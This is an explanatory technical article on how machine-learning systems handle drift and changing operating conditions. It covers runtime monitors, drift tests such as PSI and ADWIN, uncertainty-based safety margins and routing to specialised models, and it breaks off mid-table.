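# Specialised models, redundancy and safety channels in machine-learning systems facing changing conditions

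## Why conditions change and what an architecture can do about it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with the known answers for a large set of past cases. In many production systems, the developers then freeze those numbers and deploy the model. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a software architect as saying that "prediction models predict the past". As the weather, customers, sensors and prices around a frozen model change, its errors tend to rise.

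Engineers can retrain the model on newer data, or they can build the system from several models and checks so that some part of it still works when conditions change. The second approach concerns architecture, meaning the choice of components and how they connect. It borrows from older fault-tolerant software and from aviation, where majority voting among redundant units is common.

### What drifts, and how fast

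A model is trained on examples of inputs x and right answers y, drawn from a joint distribution P(x, y). This distribution is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is given the input. Either factor can change after training. A change in P(x) over time is called input drift, and a change in P(y | x) is called concept drift. Usage varies, however. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and calls a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift.

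A camera at night is an example of input drift. *CaDrift* (2026) illustrates this kind of drift with weather, since what counts as a car is the same in rain and in sunshine. It is also the same in the dark, so the correct answers do not change. The model still makes errors if its training set contained few dark images, because nothing in training then forced its outputs on them to be correct.

*Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates concept drift with a news recommender: a reader's interests change while the supply of articles stays the same. Every input looks ordinary, but the old answers are wrong. Concept drift is therefore usually harder to notice, because detecting it typically takes fresh labels (newly confirmed right answers). A recommender gets those from clicks within minutes, while a lender may wait years to find out whether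 a borrower repays.

Input drift can be large and harmless. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of the 428 input features in a set of 590,000 card transactions had shifted between the first and second half of the data, yet the fraud model's accuracy fell inconsistently or not at all. Inputs corrupted by a broken feed or sensor can look like drift. The corruption changes the observed P(x) but not the relation worth learning, so a model that adapts to the corrupted data gets worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that a detector which monitors only the error rate may be unable to distinguish corruption from drift.

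Drift also differs in speed.

- Sudden drift happens at one moment. A lender that rewrites its underwriting policy gives its loan model a different population of borrowers the next day. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on consumer behaviour.
- Gradual drift takes a stretch of time, as when the tastes of a recommender's users shift over weeks.
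- Recurring drift brings old conditions back. The camera meets darkness every evening, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) names the seasons, and *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) names the fraud that spikes around Black Friday each year.

Under recurring drift, an old model is worth keeping because its conditions will return. Under gradual drift in the strict sense, cases from the old and new conditions arrive mixed for a while, so neither an old model nor a new one suits all of them.

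The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as weather, place, speed or user group, in which a system is meant to work. Makers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. A car-park camera specified for daylight is outside its operating domain at midnight, even if neither the camera nor the model has changed. A system can also fail to stay inside its domain. If a vehicle's software misclassifies the weather, for example, it may keep relying on a camera in light that the camera cannot handle.

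### Wrong with nothing broken

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In the definitions Myllyaho and colleagues use, a fault is a defect in a component, an error is the incorrect functioning that results when an input activates the fault, and a failure is a departure from the service the system should deliver. One of their interviewees described a platform where an off-by-one mistake in the code gave each user the predictions meant for the previous user. The coding mistake was the fault, the mismatched list inside the system was the error, and the meaningless recommendations that users saw were the failure. Fault tolerance means preventing an error from becoming a failure.

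Learned models fit this scheme badly. If a model is right on 99% of inputs, usually no line of code is responsible for its errors on the other 1%. Myllyaho and colleagues extend the term "fault" to such systems, calling them faulty by paradigm instead of by design. The car industry has coined a separate term, functional insufficiency, for a limitation that makes a component behave dangerously in some circumstances although nothing in it is broken. The standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448, known as Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), deals with insufficiencies. TNO (2025), the Dutch research organisation, describes the aim of SOTIF as ensuring that a system is safe even when it works as designed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that an insufficiency can lie in the specification, which left some situation out, or in the component's performance.

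*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a road test in which a car turns right at a T-junction. Its software detects and tracks a pedestrian correctly but fails to predict that the pedestrian will step into the road. The car does not slow down, and the human driver takes over. The car has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262. Redundancy of the kind that protects against a processor failure would not have helped, because a second, identical copy of the software would have made the same prediction.

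A disengagement is the moment in a test when automated driving ends and a human takes control. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements that companies had reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites this work and attributes 69% of the disengagements to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that another 9% had no clear cause and that in the remaining 8% the system had correctly handed over by itself with no hazard.

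The ratio is less certain than it looks. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where the company's report clearly claimed one, and they call the reports ambiguous. The Safety Shell paper shares several authors with theirs, so its use of the numbers adds no independent support. Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by a different scheme. Its closest category to a fault is "system", which covers hardware, software and system performance and made up 11% of the reports in 2022 and 24% in 2023. The increase probably owes much to a change in which companies filed, since Apple submitted 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of those for 2023. Drivers also disengage out of caution, so disengagements are a poor proxy for crashes.

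Fu and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on companies' written accounts. They watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours in total, and found 71 driving scenarios in which the software's picture of the road or its plan was visibly wrong. They judged that 62 of these could have ended in a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. The system did not warn of an internal fault in any of them. The exact shares are uncertain, but it seems safe to conclude that most trouble in these tests came from software doing its normal job badly. Newer figures of this kind may not be published, because California DMV proposed to replace disengagement reports with other measures. The rules announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*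 (2026) focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

### What five architects had seen and built

Outside driving, much less is documented about how practitioners protect a system from its own model. In October 2020, Myllyaho and colleagues at the University of Helsinki interviewed five software architects at Finnish companies with international operations, for about two hours each. The architects had between 5 and 20 years of industrial experience with machine learning, in media, banking, telecommunications, cars and consulting. The interviewers began with open questions, then presented a list of designs drawn from research papers and traditional fault-tolerant software. For each design, they asked whether it made sense, whether the respondent had used it and whether it could be used.

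The architects described three sorts of misbehaviour. Sometimes a model gives a plainly wrong output for a particular input. Sometimes the incoming data is broken or incomplete, such as when fields are empty. Sometimes the model decays because the inputs drift away from the training data, for example when the make-up of the user base changes. All five architects stressed that the harm depends on the setting. An error in a medical device can kill a patient, while an error in a video recommender means, in one respondent's words, "looking stupid". Problems could also go unnoticed for a long time. For example, a system may be well into production and each feature may seem to work, but revenue does not rise.

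Their verdicts on the proposed designs were mixed, which suggests they were not just being polite. All five mentioned monitoring the statistics of incoming data, which was not on the researchers' list. They preferred fixed limits on outputs to fixed limits on inputs, but warned that too many limits leave a model able to return only what its makers already expected. They mostly dismissed measuring a model's use of computing resources as a safeguard. They also dismissed spare copies of the same model, which in their view protect against failures in the machines running it but not against faults in the model itself. Only one had used a check for unfamiliar inputs, and only one had knowingly monitored the activity inside a neural network, finding it laborious.

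For redundant models, the researchers had proposed recovery blocks, in which a second model takes over when a check rejects the first one's output. The architects found this somewhat useful but leaned towards deciding in advance which model should get which kind of input. Two explicitly preferred bandits, which send more inputs to whichever model has been doing best. All but one had seen voting in use and were mostly satisfied with the results. One had used a default output on a media site, where the front page shows the most popular items if the recommender returns nothing acceptable. The table summarises Myllyaho and colleagues' assessment, which they based on these answers.

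| Pattern | Advantage | Drawback | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by prior knowledge ("input switch") | Each input goes to the model best suited to it | Demands very detailed knowledge of the inputs and the models; needs several models | Inputs come in several forms or contain distinct sub-problems |
| Multi-armed bandit | Tolerates changes in the data; makes it safer to introduce a new model | Needs several models and a measure of success | Inputs that evolve naturally; mature products with several past model versions |
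| Voting | Can remove surprising wrong outputs | Hard to implement; needs several models and much computation | Teams with strong data-science skills |
| Recovery blocks with different models | Offer a potentially effective substitute when the first model errs | Need a way to recognise a wrong output; need several models and much computation | High dependability requirements that simpler fallbacks cannot meet |
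| Default outputs and other simple fallbacks | Predictable and cheap | Cruder results than a better model would give | Nearly always, as the last resort |

The researchers interviewed only five people, whom they found through existing contacts between the university and industry. They stopped at five because the last interviews brought no significant new insights, and they do not claim that the results are statistically representative. A more serious limit for a designer is that the study records opinion and experience. Nobody measured error rates with and without a pattern, so the table's "advantage" column lists informed expectations. Later work suggests that others share the architects' concerns and use similar designs. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Their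 most frequent runtime problem was declining model performance, whose causes included drift, bad data and unseen edge cases. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) cites the Finnish interviews and describes a payment-risk system at the company Trustly that keeps separate fallback models for when a bank's data fails to arrive.

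### Why retraining alone does not suffice

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, and some systems may need only regular updates. Dasari simulated a simple linear model that was updated after every example, and in 54 comparisons, no schedule of full retraining improved it by a practically meaningful amount. But that model received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. Many real systems receive it late, and many use a model that stays fixed between retrains.

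If a retrain starts at time t, the old model stays in use until t + T_retrain + T_deploy, when training and deployment are complete. In Dasari's runs with frozen models, the choice of when to retrain made a difference of 15 to 55 percentage points to accuracy after the change. A trigger based on the error rate used most of its permitted retrains responding to noise before anything had changed, and a statistical change detector missed gradual drift. Retraining at fixed intervals did better than both triggers under sudden and gradual drift, but the triggers did better under recurring drift.

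Human response adds to the delay. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 40% of respondents needed from three days to more than a week to identify and resolve a runtime problem. This can take longer when nobody is monitoring the model, and *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), an international survey, estimates that teams monitor fewer than 40% of models in production. A week's delay can be acceptable for a recommender, but a car that drives into a tunnel needs a working view of the road within moments.

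Cost also limits retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) compares the cost of retraining with the cost of prediction errors using the ratio α = c / (eN), where c is the cost of one retrain, e the cost per unit of prediction loss, and N the number of predictions in a period. The larger α is, the more error must accumulate to justify retraining.

Myllyaho and colleagues observe that a team cannot really know whether a retrained model works adequately inside the system before deploying it. Sadeghian and colleagues note that a retrained model sometimes performs worse than its predecessor, especially when the supposed drift was corrupted data. They propose a canary release, in which the team tries the new model on live traffic in stages and returns to the old version if the new one does badly.

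Their own measurements show that such checks do not always help. When one retrain was penalised no more heavily than one wrong prediction, removing the canary raised the net benefit on 11 of 13 data streams. On the stream designed to show the value of rolling back after corruption, the rollbacks were triggered, but the method still did worse than plain retraining. However, these tests weight all wrong predictions equally, which suits a recommender much better than a braking system. Where a single error can injure someone, it is hard to justify an unchecked replacement by its average performance.

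An architecture can have the alternatives in place before the change comes. It does not abolish retraining, since specialised models and monitors age too, but it gives the system something to do in the meantime. These are the parts available to a designer:

- monitors, which judge at run time whether a model's input, output or internal state deserves trust;
- specialised models, each for one part of the operating domain, and a router that decides which of them handles an input;
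- bandits and related methods, which shift weight between models as the data changes;
- N-version systems, in which N different models do the same task at the same time and a voter combines their outputs;
- a safety channel, usually simpler than the learned main channel, which checks that channel and can limit its output or replace it with a fallback such as a default answer or a safe stop;
- several complete channels, with an arbiter that decides which one is in control.

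## Detecting that a model is outside the conditions it knows

A model returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training set. The model behind the daylight car-park camera still reports cars at midnight, sometimes with high confidence. The rest of the system can react only if a monitor flags the problem. The monitor outputs either a verdict (accept or reject) or a score, which a threshold converts into a verdict.

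*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for models that interpret sensor data and groups them largely by their source of information. The table roughly follows that grouping and adds tests on whole windows of data.

| Monitor | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Single measurements, such as speed or position | Whether each lies within preset limits | Accept or reject | Errors within the limits; odd combinations of normal values |
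| Novelty detection | The raw input | How far the input is from the training data | Novelty score | Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Uncertainty estimate | One or more outputs of the model | How confident the outputs are, or how much they disagree | Confidence or probability of error | Confident errors |
| Activation monitor | Values inside the neural network | Whether they resemble values recorded in training | Accept or reject, or a distance | Differences the network never learned to represent |
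| Distribution test | A window of inputs or outputs | How far the window differs from a reference sample | One alarm per window | Single bad inputs; changes in the right answer that leave the tested data unchanged |

### What the monitors compute

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these monitors, built for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The range check compares six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a roll between −10 and 10 degrees. Engineers can read and verify such rules, which helps with certification. But the dataset recorded no weather, so the check accepts a foggy image taken from a permitted position.

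Their novelty detector computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. It rejects the image if any property falls far into the tails of the training distribution. According to Ferreira and colleagues, simple checks on image properties are good at finding sensor defects and changes in light, but miss new kinds of object. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct its input, is more likely to detect changed content because it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, but it may generalise differently from the model it monitors.

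A classifier's confidence score can serve as an uncertainty estimate without extra computation, but these scores are often too high. Two common alternatives collect several answers to the same input and treat disagreement among them as a sign of high uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random.

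Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested an ensemble of five networks and dropout with 20 runs on pictures of cars, pedestrians and other traffic objects. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In simulated heavy rain, the accuracy of the plain network fell from 94.8% to 72.9%, but its calibration error rose only from 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, so its confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy. The ensemble did better in the rain (77.5% accuracy, 1.3 points), while dropout lowered accuracy to 69.7% and improved calibration slightly. Calibration errors were larger for unusual objects such as concrete mixers and seated people, at 4.4 to 6.7 points across the three methods. These figures come from the most robust of the three network designs they tried. Because calibration error is an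 average, a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about a particular pedestrian.

An activation monitor checks a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer before the output whenever the model detected a runway correctly, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. At run time, the monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside every box. Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on which layer to monitor, and results vary between datasets.

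Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem goes beyond the choice of layer. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure on its internal features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that would have shown the dogs to be unfamiliar. Uncertainty estimates can also miss unfamiliar inputs, since a classifier can be quite sure that a dog is a cat.

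Some errors are easier to detect from outside the model. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that reject objects that appear and disappear between successive video frames, and others that compare a camera model's output with laser measurements. Laser comparisons work well for geometric tasks, but a simple distance sensor is little help in checking an object's type.

### Judging a window instead of one input

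Suppose the car-park camera takes more and more of its images at dusk. Its engineers sort the training images by brightness into ten bins, each holding 10% of the images. Of the latest 200 images, the two darkest bins hold 20% each, the next four hold 10% each, and the four brightest hold 5% each. Every image's brightness is within the training range, so no single image looks abnormal.

A common drift measure, the population stability index (PSI), compares the reference share p of each bin with its new share q:

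PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

Each of the two darkest bins contributes 0.10 × ln 2 = 0.069, the four middle bins contribute nothing, and each of the four brightest contributes −0.05 × ln 0.5 = 0.035. The total is 0.277, which is above the usual threshold of 0.2, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here that gap is about 0.20, because 40% of the new images and 20% of the old ones fall in the two darkest bins. With a large reference sample and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 1.36/√n for a window of n images. The threshold is therefore about 0.10 for 200 images but 0.34 for 16, so the same change can go unnoticed in a short window.

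Short windows can also cause false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, random variation gives a ten-bin PSI an average of roughly 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 inputs, close to the alarm threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on an average of less than half a day out of the 30 at every batch size. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it.

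Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007 to avoid fixing the window's length in advance. It keeps a growing window of recent values, for instance 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. In its basic form, it signals drift and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

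ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with m = n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁).

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerated chance of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 and 500 predictions in each part, the error rate must change by 15 percentage points to be detected. With 5,000 in each part, a change of about 5 points is enough. The window shrinks quickly after a large change and grows while conditions are stable, but small changes take thousands of observations to detect. Tracking errors also requires the correct answers, which may arrive late.

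Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared single-input and window monitors on aerial photographs. They trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. When they set six single-input detectors to catch 95% of the images from the new collection, the detectors also rejected between 83% and 88% of images from the original one, which makes them useless for screening images. The window tests generally detected the shift more often as the window grew from 16 to 64 images, and one did well even at 16. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the window tests, so the size of their advantage is unclear. It also omits the time needed to fill a window, which would be 6.4 seconds for 64 images at 10 frames a second.

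A detector may correctly report drift that does not matter. In Dasari's card transactions, for example, many input features shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms over such harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether the model's expected loss has risen too far above its normal level, which is closer to what an operator needs to know, and limits the probability of a false alarm.

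### Acting on an uncertainty estimate

A monitor can replace an uncertain value with a more cautious one instead of rejecting it. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to do this. In its example, one truck follows another, and a learned component estimates the road friction under the leading truck. If the estimate is too low, the following truck underestimates how hard the leading truck can brake and stays too close. The safe default is therefore the highest plausible friction, 1.1.

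- An uncertainty supervisor receives one value and the probability that it is too low. If that probability exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor substitutes the default.
- A safety margin selector receives the whole distribution of possible values. It picks the lowest friction for which the probability of being too low is within the limit.
- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor works like the plain supervisor, but its limit depends on the situation. It can be looser when an error would do less harm.
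- An adaptive safety margin selector combines the full distribution with such a variable limit.

Suppose the best estimate of friction is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the component adds a fixed margin of 0.20 to reach 1.00. Assuming a normal distribution, the true friction exceeds 1.00 about 3 times in 100,000. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a supervisor rejects 1.00 and uses 1.10 instead. A margin selector chooses 1.01, which meets the limit and lets the truck follow more closely than with 1.10.

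Groß and colleagues simulated trucks travelling at 60 to 80 km/h in four kinds of weather, from dry roads to freezing rain. They drew friction values from normal distributions with a larger spread in bad weather. They accepted an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 when a driver was supervising, which they assumed for half of the time, and 1 in a million otherwise. The table gives the average required gap for two reaction times.

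| Method | Gap, 0.1 s reaction | Gap, 0.8 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One uncertainty estimate fixed at design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern cut the gap by 4.3 metres in both cases, which is 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. Most of the gain came from passing on the full distribution. Adapting the limit added only about 0.3 metres.

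The simulation measured performance. It did not count collisions or otherwise measure safety, because the accepted uncertainty was an input. It also assumed that the component's uncertainty estimates were exactly right, since the same distributions produced both the friction values and the uncertainties. Real estimates are much cruder. Diet and colleagues measured average calibration errors of around one to several percentage points, while the truck example relies on probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or less. An error in the far tail of the distribution could remove the safety margin without showing up in an ordinary calibration test.

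### How often monitors are right

Ferreira and colleagues report that evaluations of monitors use different methods and reach conflicting results. They cite an earlier benchmark, by some of the same researchers, in which most novelty-based monitors produced many false alarms and misses when judged by whether the model was wrong. They argue for judging monitors this way because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

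Dario and colleagues did so with their runway monitors. The model made an error on 20.2% of ordinary test images. The shares below are of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Novelty detector | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Activation monitor | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the combination was only slightly better than chance. The activation monitor was more selective, and the model was wrong on 38% of the images that this monitor rejected. The comparison slightly undervalues the range check, which is meant to reject images from outside the operating domain even when the model is right.

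The same monitors behaved very differently on corrupted images. With light random noise, the novelty detector rejected nearly every image, although the model was still right on 68% of them. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the activation monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues suggest running the novelty detector first, so that the activation monitor receives only fairly normal images. They conclude that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical use.

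Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained monitors to predict, from weather, scene, time of day and image quality, when an object detector would miss something on the road. A decision tree caught errors in 19% of images and wrongly rejected 21%, while random guessing caught errors in 20% and wrongly rejected 24%. Their own monitor, built from readable fuzzy rules, wrongly rejected only 1.4% of images but caught errors in only 1.8%, leaving errors in about 40% undetected. In a second test, limited to dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead, it caught none. The paper presents this as improving safety without hurting availability, but the results support only the claim about availability. The comparison between monitors is also rough, because caught and missed errors should add up to the same total for each monitor, but the totals range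 from 40% to 47%.

A false-alarm rate measured in one set of conditions may not carry over to another. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) makes this point about object detectors, whose fixed confidence threshold gives different rates of misses and false alarms under blur, noise or fog. The error rates of a monitor that relies on such scores can therefore change in the conditions it is supposed to flag.

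### From rates to alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, did this conversion for surveillance monitors that flag unusual frames, using deliberately simple detectors. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the detectors raised a median of about 26,000 false alarms an hour on the scene used for calibration and about 32,000 on other scenes. Detection on the other scenes was no better than chance (an average AUROC of 0.499, against 0.704 on the calibration scene).

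False alarms are a bigger problem when out-of-domain inputs are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are outside the operating domain, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 95 of them, but it also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. For about half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be around 0.1%.

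The usual remedy is smoothing, for example by raising an alarm only after three rejected frames in a row. If false alarms at a rate of 0.1% were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would occur about once in three years of continuous operation. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch of glare that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 36 false rejections an hour arrive in about 3.6 runs averaging ten frames each. About three of those runs last long enough to pass the filter, so smoothing achieves very little. Groß and colleagues list this dependence between time steps as an open problem for their patterns too.

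Smoothing also delays the alarm. At 10 frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 108 km/h travels six metres in that time. In the stopped-car example of Salvi and colleagues, a tracker keeps an object through brief gaps in detection but loses it after nine consecutive misses. They calculate that five more misses, which take half a second at this frame rate, lead to a crash. A monitor that began counting only when the track was lost and waited for six bad frames would therefore raise its alarm too late.

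## Sending each input to a specialised model

A monitor can reject the car-park camera's frames at midnight, but the operator still has no count of the cars. If the engineers have trained a specialised model on night images, a router can send the frames to that model instead.

Building such a system takes five steps.

1. Divide the operating domain into parts, such as day and night, or one part per country.
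2. Train a model for each part, or test several existing models and keep the best one for each.
3. Find a signal that shows which part the system is in now.
4. Write or train a rule that turns the signal into a choice of model.
5. Decide what happens near the borders between parts, and in conditions that belong to none of them.

Dividing the domain is difficult because conditions combine. Three levels of light, three of rain and three of fog give 27 combinations, and few datasets contain enough foggy, rainy nights to train a model on. In its *Multi-Model Decision-Maker* design pattern, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, suggests using different models in different geographic regions, for example, but warns that development effort grows in proportion to the number of models. The domain is therefore worth dividing only where the division changes the errors a lot.

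The router needs an explicit way to handle unknown conditions. A router that can only choose between "day" and "night" will assign a snowstorm to one of them. The system can send such inputs to a general model, or a novelty detector can reject them and trigger a fallback.

### When routing pays

Suppose two specialists are each right on 95% of inputs from their own condition and 60% of inputs from the other's. A generalist, one model trained on both conditions, is right on 90% everywhere. If the router picks the correct specialist for a share r of the inputs, the accuracy of the whole system is

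0.95r + 0.60(1 − r) = 0.60 + 0.35r.

The system exceeds the generalist's 90% only if the router is right more than about 86% of the time (0.30/0.35). It reaches 88% with a router that is right 80% of the time, about 93% with one that is right 95% of the time, and 95% with a perfect router, five points above the generalist.

In general, with accuracy s for the right specialist, w for the wrong one and g for the generalist, the break-even point is

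r = (g − w) / (s − w).

The router accuracy required is sensitive to all three numbers. If the generalist improves from 90% to 93%, the router must be right 94% of the time. With the generalist at 90%, a router that is right 67% of the time is enough if the wrong specialist is still 80% accurate.

However, a high average accuracy can hide a serious failure in one condition. If only 10% of frames are recorded at night, a router that always picks the day model is right 90% of the time. The system's overall accuracy is then 91.5%, which is higher than the generalist's, but its accuracy at night is only 60%. Where errors at night matter, the router has to pass the break-even test in each condition separately.

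The formula also assumes that misrouted inputs are typical, but a day-and-night router will make most of its mistakes at dusk. If both specialists are right on 80% of dusk images and the generalist on 88%, no router can make the specialists worth using there. A system can keep the generalist for such cases. If the router outputs the probability that it is night, the figures above favour the night model when the probability is over 86%, the day model when it is under 14%, and the generalist in between. These thresholds work only if the router's probabilities are well calibrated.

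### Recognising the condition

| Signal | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Light sensor, rain sensor | Engineers can read and test the rule | Conditions at the sensor may differ from those in the image; the sensor can fail |
| Location | Country or map region | Cheap and rarely wrong | Only a rough guide to the actual conditions |
| Input format | Colour or infrared image | The system can read it from the file | Separates only inputs that differ in form |
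| Learned classifier | Estimate from blur and brightness | Can pick up combinations that no sensor measures | Can fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the models |
| Learned prediction of errors | Probability that model 1 is right | Aims directly at the errors | Needs many examples of each model's errors |

A direct measurement is easier to verify, but it may measure the wrong thing. For example, when a car approaches a tunnel, a light sensor on its roof measures full daylight while the camera is pointed at the tunnel's dark interior.

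*Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking* (Sachdeva, Ganeshkumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that uses a light sensor to choose a detector. The motorised turret follows a coffee mug about 0.9 metres away, using a colour camera and a thermal camera. The researchers blended the two images in 11 ratios and trained a small detector for each ratio at each of three light levels, for a total of 33 detectors trained on about 22,000 images. They kept one detector per level, and the system switches between these three when the measured light crosses 10 or 1,000 lux.

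The table compares the chosen detectors with YOLOv11 nano, a generic detector trained on colour photographs of everyday objects.

| Light level | Chosen blend (colour/thermal) | Mean confidence | Generic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 lux | 80/20 | 92.8% | 82.6% |
| 10 to 1,000 lux | 90/10 | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Below 10 lux | 40/60 | 71.0% | 54.1% |

These figures are confidence scores, and a detector can be confident but wrong. The researchers also left out frames with clearly spurious detections. The difference in the dark was not statistically significant, even though the chosen detector averaged 68% on the blue mugs and 77% on the black ones and the generic detector scored zero on both.

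Even if the gains are real, they may have little to do with routing. The chosen detectors had a thermal camera and had trained on mugs, while the generic one had neither. In full light, the 90/10 detector scored 93.0%, so changing the blend between the two brighter levels gained nothing. The researchers also tested each specialist only at its own light level, so w, the accuracy of the wrong specialist, is unknown. There was no generalist trained on the same images, so g is unknown too.

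Reda, El sheimy and Moussa (2026) trained a router instead in *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. For each road image, it chooses either YOLO11, a detector that is good at local patterns such as texture, or RT-DETR, a detector that is better at relating distant parts of an image. The router is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Its inputs are the image's brightness, blur, entropy and density of edges, which are similar to the properties Dario and colleagues used for novelty detection. To create the training labels, the researchers ran both detectors on each image and recorded which did better.

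Only the chosen detector has to run, so the router adds little computation. On images artificially degraded with noise, blur and changes in brightness, it scored up to 4 points higher than the better single detector in mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a system finds and locates objects on a scale from 0 to 100.

A router can also divide inputs by what the models get wrong, rather than by weather or light. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, used a chain of three models to classify road signs this way. A gate, itself a neural network, estimates the probability that model 1 will be right. If this is above 0.9, model 1 classifies the image. Otherwise the image goes to a second gate and model 2, which was trained only on images that the first gate had rejected. If the second gate rejects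 it too, it goes to a third gate and model 3. If the third gate also rejects the image, the system gives no classification and can trigger a safety measure such as slowing down.

| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
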